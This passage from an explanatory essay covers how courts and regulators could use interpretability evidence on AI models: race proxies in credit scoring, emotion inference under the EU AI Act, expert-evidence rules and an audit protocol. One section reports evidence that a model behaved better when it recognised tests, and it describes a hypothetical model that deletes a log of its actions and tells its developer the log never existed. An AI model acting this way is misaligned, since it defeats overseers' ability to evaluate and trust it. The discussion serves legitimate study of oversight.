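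The result depends heavily on $B$, which Sharma leaves to the company. In Californian census data, people recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the population and at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With $B = 3$ the threshold is 28%, so education counts as a proxy, but with $B = 19$, the value used in the simulations, the threshold would be 72% and education would pass easily. Sharma suggests choosing $B$ by looking at inputs that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. The test would then be consistent with current practice but could not show whether that practice is lawful. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

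The test also examines only a model's inputs. It can flag an input that the model ignores, and it can pass several inputs that reveal race only in combination. Sharma acknowledges the second problem and relies on disparate-impact testing to deal with it. Under the Bureau's new reading, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer gives lenders a reason to do that testing.

Sharma's proposed remedy has a related weakness, which is that the lending model might be able to undo it. The method adjusts a revealing input instead of deleting it, by adding a correction calculated from the applicant's other inputs, and the adjusted version passes the test. The lending model also receives those other inputs, so a flexible enough model could learn to calculate the correction and subtract it. For example, if the original value is 7 and the correction is −3, the model receives 4 and could subtract −3 to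 recover the 7. Sharma reports that the adjusted inputs kept much of their predictive value, but did not test whether the models had reconstructed the originals. Testing this would require experiments on the trained model.

### Whether a language model infers a user's emotion

The dispute over emotion is more about what counts as an inference than about how to measure an input. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the AI Act's workplace and education ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban covers software that judges someone's mood from the way they type, but not software that judges it from the content of a written message. An office chatbot that reads only the words of a message is therefore probably outside the ban, whatever its activations encode. The question is harder for a voice assistant because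 it can also respond to a trembling voice.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions. The research was about why the model sometimes appears to have emotional reactions, so it does not establish that the model keeps track of a user's feelings. Anthropic suggests that models may develop these representations because training pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits.

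A representation of anger could stand for the user's anger, the anger of someone the user is describing, or the tone of the model's next sentence. To separate these in a voice assistant, an auditor could record an actor reading the same neutral words calmly and angrily, then calmly describing an angry customer. A probe that detects anger in the angry reading but not in the calm description is more likely to track the speaker's anger. Patching the relevant activations between the first two recordings would show whether those activations affect the reply. The auditor should patch several layers, because a mood might affect the reply at a much later layer than the one where a probe detects it best, as *Encoded Early, Used Late* found for a user's expertise.

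On a broad reading of the ban, an assistant infers an employee's emotion whenever it derives the emotion from their voice and represents it internally. The Commission describes inference as deducing information through analytical and other processes, which need not produce a visible label. This reading would also stop a company from avoiding the ban by hiding an emotion score inside a larger model. But it could cover almost any capable voice assistant that an employer provides, including one that only takes dictation.

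The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system refers to the system's purpose. Read narrowly, it excludes a general assistant that represents emotion as a by-product of learning to predict speech, because recognising emotion is not the assistant's purpose. However, an employer could use the by-product deliberately, for example by asking the assistant which employees sounded unhappy.

The narrow reading fits the wording better when an assistant represents emotion without acting on it. The case for applying the ban is much stronger if the assistant reports the emotion, or if changing only the emotion in a worker's voice changes an assessment of that worker. Because the ban's scope is limited, the same activations could be lawful when a customer is speaking but not when an employee is.

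### Internal evidence in system cards

AI developers describe their own tests in *system cards*, which they publish when they release a model. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic used evidence from inside the model to investigate whether it behaved better because it recognised tests. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested could pass every ordinary safety test.

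Anthropic's researchers found representations associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios, suppressed them, and repeated some of the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This result is better evidence than a probe would provide, because it shows that the model's good behaviour depended partly on something in those representations.

The suppressed representations may not have represented awareness of being tested. They might respond to any implausible story, or suppressing them might make the model worse at noticing suspicious requests. A control with random directions would not distinguish between these explanations. A better comparison would include implausible stories that are plainly not tests and realistic tests that give no sign of being artificial.

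Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, warned that it could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained the low deception rates it measured. Anthropic's experiment makes that concern more credible, but it does not show how often the model would deceive people in ordinary use. A finding of no increase in misbehaviour would also have been inconclusive, because the model might have recognised the tests through representations that the researchers did not suppress.

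Claims about deception itself are also limited by the shortage of reliably labelled examples that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda described. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, avoids some of these difficulties by referring mainly to conduct. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days, including when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This conduct counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

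Most of the evidence in a system card comes from such evaluations, so it would not trigger this duty. A representation of deception that never affects the model's behavior would not trigger it either, because the duty applies only if the model uses a deceptive technique. But suppose a model working on a real task deletes a log of its actions and tells the developer that the log was never created. The log and the message would be the main evidence. Internal evidence could help show whether the model represented the log as deleted when it sent the message, or had lost track of what it had done. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so it is uncertain whether an honest mistake with the same effect would count.

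The exclusion also depends on the actual setting, not on how the model represents it. If a model deceives its developer during real work because it represents the work as a test, the exclusion does not apply. Evidence of that representation might explain the incident but would not remove the duty to report it.

### Who can examine the activations

An outside test for race requires the model's activations and labels for race, but lenders often separate the people who have access to each. Many of those interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described a barrier between the people who build credit models and those who test them for discrimination. Only the testers are allowed to see data on race, and some firms don't let the builders see the test results. One interviewee said builders were told to change a model but had no way of knowing how. One lender gave builders an automatic bias check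 but limited how often they could run it, because repeated runs could reveal information about applicants' race. These barriers are meant to keep race out of lending decisions, but they also make it harder to discover that a model has reconstructed race.

People outside the company usually have less information. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviewed 15 US enforcement actions and identified barriers to information and missing data on protected groups as two of the main practical problems. Upstart's monitor had unusually good access because Upstart had agreed to provide it. But the company updated its model before the monitor finished analysing the alternative model, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions.

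Two AI developers have recently given outsiders closer access. One is Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

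OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions could cause particular problems for interpretability evidence. To check a claim that a model represents a user's emotion, other researchers need to know which layer the assessors examined, how they found the direction, what examples they used and what their control experiments showed. A company might regard some of these details as confidential. If they are redacted, nobody else could reproduce the published conclusion, even if it is accurate. If publication is delayed, the company may have replaced the model by the time the findings appear.

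The agreed scope also determines what assessors test. An assessor looking for deception may never test whether the model infers employees' emotions or treats loan applicants differently by race. Bank examiners have legal power to choose what to investigate, while the AI assessors depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Those agreements give a rejected loan applicant no right to request a test.

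## What a court would need before relying on this evidence

A rejected loan applicant has no general right to test a lender's model, but one who sues can ask a judge to order the lender to hand it over. Courts disagree about such orders. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* contrasts a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling and a 2015 California ruling, which let developers of DNA-analysis software keep their source code secret, with a 2021 New Jersey ruling that made a developer show its code to the defence under a protective order. If the applicant gets the model, their expert must still convince the judge that the method is reliable and then the jury that the model broke the law.

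### Two decisions about the same evidence

In an American civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Before a jury hears an expert, the judge applies Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony:

- will help whoever decides the facts
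- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those principles and methods reliably to the case.

Many courts used to leave these points to the jury. A 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the rule's text to stop this, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules.

The judge and the jury apply the same standard to different questions. The judge decides whether the method is reliable, and the jury decides whether this lender's model used race. Scientists use a 5% significance threshold to answer a different question from either of these. If a probe does better on the lender's model than on all but 4% of untrained networks, that does not mean there is a 96% chance that the model computes race.

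The rest of the evidence also matters. Suppose an expert's test multiplies by nine the odds that a model uses race. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 20, the test raises the probability to 31% and the claimant loses. If the other evidence includes internal emails that put the odds at 1 to 4, the same test raises the probability to 69% and the claimant wins.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts, but it does not clearly cover a non-expert witness who reports an AI system's output. In 2025 the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

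The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not publish it for new comments. In June its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Lexvisio (2026) reported that the drafters scheduled a meeting with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that even if the project continues, the rule is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

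This delay changes little for most disputes about a model's internals. Rule 702 already covers an expert who trains a probe and testifies about the result. It also covers an expert who has an AI agent run the experiments, because testifying experts must show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

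Draft Rule 707 would apply if a lender's compliance manager offered an automated auditing tool's report of "no use of race detected" as evidence without an expert witness. The draft defines AI broadly enough to include a probe, because a probe is a machine-based system that makes predictions.

The draft's explanatory note suggests what judges may ask about any such tool, though it is not law. In it, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules would have judges consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access. If nobody can explain a process, the committee would have judges reject it in most cases, unless validation studies show a low error rate. A large non-linear probe is hard to explain, so an expert who used one would probably need such studies.

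### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors federal judges can consider when deciding whether a scientific method is reliable: whether it can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a later ruling extended it to technical experts such as engineers.

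| Factor | Probes | Similarity scores | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can fail on new inputs or against untrained copies | Neither a high nor a low score settles whether the network computes the quantity | Can fail to produce the predicted change |
| Peer review | Extensive, including much criticism | Extensive, including much criticism | Extensive, with open disputes over method |
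| Error rate | Known for decoding labels, unknown for claims about computation | Unknown for regulated quantities | Known only for a few test networks |
| Standards | Recommended controls, none compulsory | No general threshold | Published advice, none compulsory |
| Acceptance | For what a layer encodes | For comparing representations | For testing use, if the controls are good |

Similarity scores are the weakest evidence, because even a near-perfect score can miss the regulated quantity. A court would be more likely to accept them in a dispute over whether one model derives from another, where weight-based methods have made few errors on models of known origin.

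Peer review deserves less weight here than judges may expect. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks work out the result of rearranging a list twice. One concluded that the networks multiplied matrices, and the other that they sorted the rearrangements into overlapping families. The researchers disagreed even though the task was simple, they knew the correct outputs, and they had every network weight and unlimited inputs. A third study reconciled the two, but a jury would be unlikely to get such a study before the trial ended.

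The error-rate factor may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Afroze criticises a 2021 federal appeals ruling, *United States v. Gissantaner*, for admitting DNA-analysis software without separate error rates for complex samples or demographic groups. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a federal judge admitted software that traces cryptocurrency payments although nobody had compiled an error rate for it. Lawyers could cite both rulings to support an interpretability expert. But developers of DNA software can check its answers on mixed samples from known people. The interpretability error rates measured so far come from test networks, and the expert would have to explain why the disputed network resembles them.

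Experts have no auditing standards to follow, so one who testified today that an analysis "complied with the guidelines" would be referring only to advice. Lan and colleagues propose that researchers develop standards, and cite the minimum reporting rules that let biologists interpret and compare experiments on gene activity. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it.

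Some state courts, including those in Illinois, make general acceptance the main test for new scientific methods, so a biometric case there could face a different test than in federal court. General acceptance depends largely on how narrowly the expert states the claim. Most researchers would accept that a well-controlled probe shows what information a layer encodes, but few would accept that it shows the network uses that information.

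In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An expert who concludes that a lender decides by race because a probe can read race at layer 10 has left such a gap. A judge could reasonably admit the probe finding and exclude the conclusion about the lender.

### The breath-test case

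The nearest precedent for a court-supervised examination of a machine's inner workings is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a device that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to let them see its source code, so the court's special master, a retired judge, had to rely on black-box tests. These check whether the device gives the right reading for a sample of known alcohol concentration. He found the Alcotest reliable after four months of testimony.

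In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back so that the defendants could have the device's code analysed at their own expense. The court saw the appeal of relying on tests with known samples alone, since if a device measures those correctly, "it matters little how the device is able to do so". But it allowed the analysis because convictions depended on the readings and Draeger, the manufacturer, had by then joined the case. Two independent testing organisations examined the code.

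They found a programming error that could make the final figure wrong when the device took a third breath sample, which it does only if the first two disagree too much. The special master had not found this error through black-box tests. The individual measurements on the printed report were still correct, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the affected results with a formula. It also wanted a disabled safety check switched back on. It rejected the defendants' broader complaint about the programming style and held that the device was generally reliable.

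In 2013 defence lawyers argued that the state had never made the software changes the court had ordered, but the court again upheld the test, as Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reported.

The Alcotest precedent is harder to follow for a neural network. The testers found the Alcotest's mistake by reading its code, and anyone could then check it. With a credit model, experts have to run experiments instead, and they can disagree about what the results mean.

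The dispute in *Chun* was about how accurately a device measured a known quantity. In a case about face geometry, the dispute is about how the network recognises people. Black-box tests of accuracy wouldn't help, because the network may recognise people perfectly by either method. The burden of proof also differs. New Jersey had to establish that its own device was reliable, whereas someone suing a lender has to prove what the lender's network does.

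Two of the court's remedies would also work well for lending models. The court ordered that only the manufacturer be able to change the software and that every printed report show the software version. Lenders often update their models, so the disputed one may no longer exist by the time of a trial. If lenders had to record the exact model version used for each decision and keep old versions, experts could examine the model that made the disputed decision.

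### Choosing a favourable test

In the Facebook case, each side's expert focused on the part of the system that helped his client. Interpretability gives experts many more ways to do this, because they can choose the method, the layer, the inputs, the strength of an intervention and the measure of its effect.

Suppose an expert for the claimant runs 180 analyses, using 3 methods at 12 layers with 5 sets of inputs. If the network doesn't compute the quantity and each analysis has a 5% false-positive rate, about nine will look positive. The expert could present one of those nine, and every step of that analysis might be correct. Correcting for all 180 analyses lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to about 0.03%. To reach that threshold with a randomised control, the expert would need at least 3,599 untrained copies of the network, none of which scored as high as the real one.

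The lender's expert could make the evidence look weaker by choosing a layer where the quantity is hard to read, or by patching only one of two redundant estimates of race. The claimant would often struggle to expose this, because the lender has had the model for years and can try analyses privately before it picks an expert.

The choice of analysis can change the result even when the analysts are honest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study of brain scans in which different research groups, none of them working for a client, got different results from the same data on the same question.

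### Explanations from the other side

European law approaches the problem through a right to an explanation. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a mobile phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk.

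The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result may. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

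The ruling's words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, but a company can probably comply by describing how inputs affect outputs. The ruling does not give anyone a right to a network's activations. Its rule on trade secrets is more useful for interpretability, since it could bring a model before a court that would otherwise not see it.

An explanation of what would have changed a decision can be true and still mislead. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income, in thousands of euros, to twice their postcode score, and approves totals of at least 50. An applicant with an income of 40 and a postcode score of 2 gets 44. The lender could truthfully say that they would have succeeded with an income of 46, or that they would have succeeded with a postcode score of 5. A lender worried about a discrimination claim would choose the first explanation because it doesn't mention the postcode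 score.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that after-the-fact explanations of a model's decisions are of little use when the parties' interests conflict. A company and its doctors who are improving a tool for detecting skin cancer all want the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that nobody can contest. Several explanations will usually fit the decision, so the bank can pick the one it prefers without an outsider being able to tell. Checking that explanation shows, at best, that it is consistent with the decision. Someone with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly.

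Their paper covers methods that explain single decisions from a table of inputs, and it does not discuss probes or patching. Its argument applies in part to those methods too. As in the example of Ana and Ben, more than one account of a network's internal steps can fit perfectly, and each side can present the one it prefers. An intervention is somewhat less open to this problem, because the opposing expert can repeat it on new applicants and may find that the predicted effect disappears.

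Testing decisions directly is sound for lending, where a matched-pair test may settle whether a name or postcode affected the result. It doesn't work for the Illinois biometric law, because two systems can recognise the same faces even if only one of them scans face geometry.

### Replies to the problem of partisan experts

Courts could have the parties agree on a protocol before anyone knows the results. Lawyers will resist any choice they expect to hurt their client, but many choices, such as how many untrained copies of the network to use, don't predictably favour either side. The judge should decide what to hold fixed, because that choice favours one side and is partly a question of law.

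Federal judges can also appoint their own expert under Rule 706. *Chun* suggests this can work, since the special master and the independent testers produced findings the court could use. But a neutral expert may prefer one method, and jurors may trust that method more than it deserves because the expert is neutral. Where the field is divided, a judge might do better to appoint two experts from different camps and ask them to list where they disagree.

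A third reply is to register the analysis in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted this reform after many published findings turned out to be false. The expert writes down the method, the layers to be analyzed and the predicted result, so the court can later see any departure from the plan. Registration is a stronger check on the claimant's expert than on the lender's, because the lender may have already run the analysis privately. Test inputs that the lender has never seen would reduce that advantage, as would an order to disclose all earlier internal tests.

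These measures address different parts of the objection by Bordt and colleagues. They limit the freedom to choose an analysis after the fact, but they can't distinguish two explanations that both fit every possible input. In that case, the protocol should require reporting a tie.

### A protocol

The following order would suit a claim that a credit model uses race. Most of it would also work for emotion or face geometry.

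1. Turn the legal term into a variable. The judge decides what "on the basis of race" means for a model, for example whether changing its estimate of race, with the applicant's finances fixed, would change the score. For the Illinois law, the variable might be the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the judge would have to say whether the network must extract it or also use it.
2. Decide what counts as an answer. Suppose a change of 1 point in a 100-point score is the smallest that matters. The answer is yes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect lies beyond 1 point in either direction, no if the whole interval lies between −1 and 1, and inconclusive otherwise. The judge may add a second measure for small groups of applicants, since opposite effects can cancel in an average.
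3. Freeze the system. The lender hands over the version that made the disputed decisions, including the steps that prepare the inputs, and a neutral person records a digital fingerprint of the files.
4. Collect the inputs. The neutral person gathers applications like those the model received, has them labelled, and seals a third of them.
5. Test from outside. If race enters through a cue that someone can edit, run matched pairs first. A large effect may make the remaining steps unnecessary.
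6. Register the internal analysis. Both experts list every layer, method, control and strength they will use, and what each side's theory predicts.
7. Check the method on known cases. A colleague gives the experts an unlabelled mixture of networks that use race and networks that don't. The experts report how many they classify correctly.
8. Run the registered tests on the disputed model. Compare probes with untrained copies, then patch all the known estimates of race in both directions, at normal strengths, alongside random and placebo directions. Report every result, including the failures.
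9. Replicate. A second team gets the frozen model and the protocol but not the results, and repeats the work on the sealed applications. It then looks for race by a different method, because repeating the same search could repeat the same mistake.

Experts are most likely to skip step 7 because it is expensive, but it is the only step that produces an error rate for the judge. For a small credit model, the whole protocol might be affordable in a class action. For a large language model, the experts could probably measure only how often the method fails to detect race, not how often it reports race falsely.

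### Why absence is harder to prove

One convincing demonstration is enough for an expert to show that a model uses race, but no finite set of experiments can show that it doesn't. The expert would have to rule out the use of race in every layer, in every form the network could store it, through every combination of redundant pathways and for every type of applicant.

Testing can still put a limit on the effect. If an expert swaps the model's estimates of race for 300 randomly chosen applicants and no decision changes, the true share of decisions that would change is probably below 1%. If the share were 1%, a sample of 300 would show no changes only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A lender that handles a million applications a year could still be deciding up to 10,000 of them differently because of these estimates. The limit applies only to the estimates the expert found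 and swapped.

The effect of an inconclusive result depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a credit case it favours the lender, because the claimant has failed to prove use. The lender doesn't have to show that race is absent, and its expert would be unwise to promise to show it. The same result would leave a manufacturer in a weaker position when seeking approval under the EU rule on drowsiness warnings, which requires the system to work without biometric information.

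A company that needs to prove its network does not compute a regulated quantity can limit what the network receives, which is better than relying on a failed search for that quantity. A drowsiness system that receives only steering wheel movements cannot scan the driver's face, and an inspector can confirm that without examining the network's activations.
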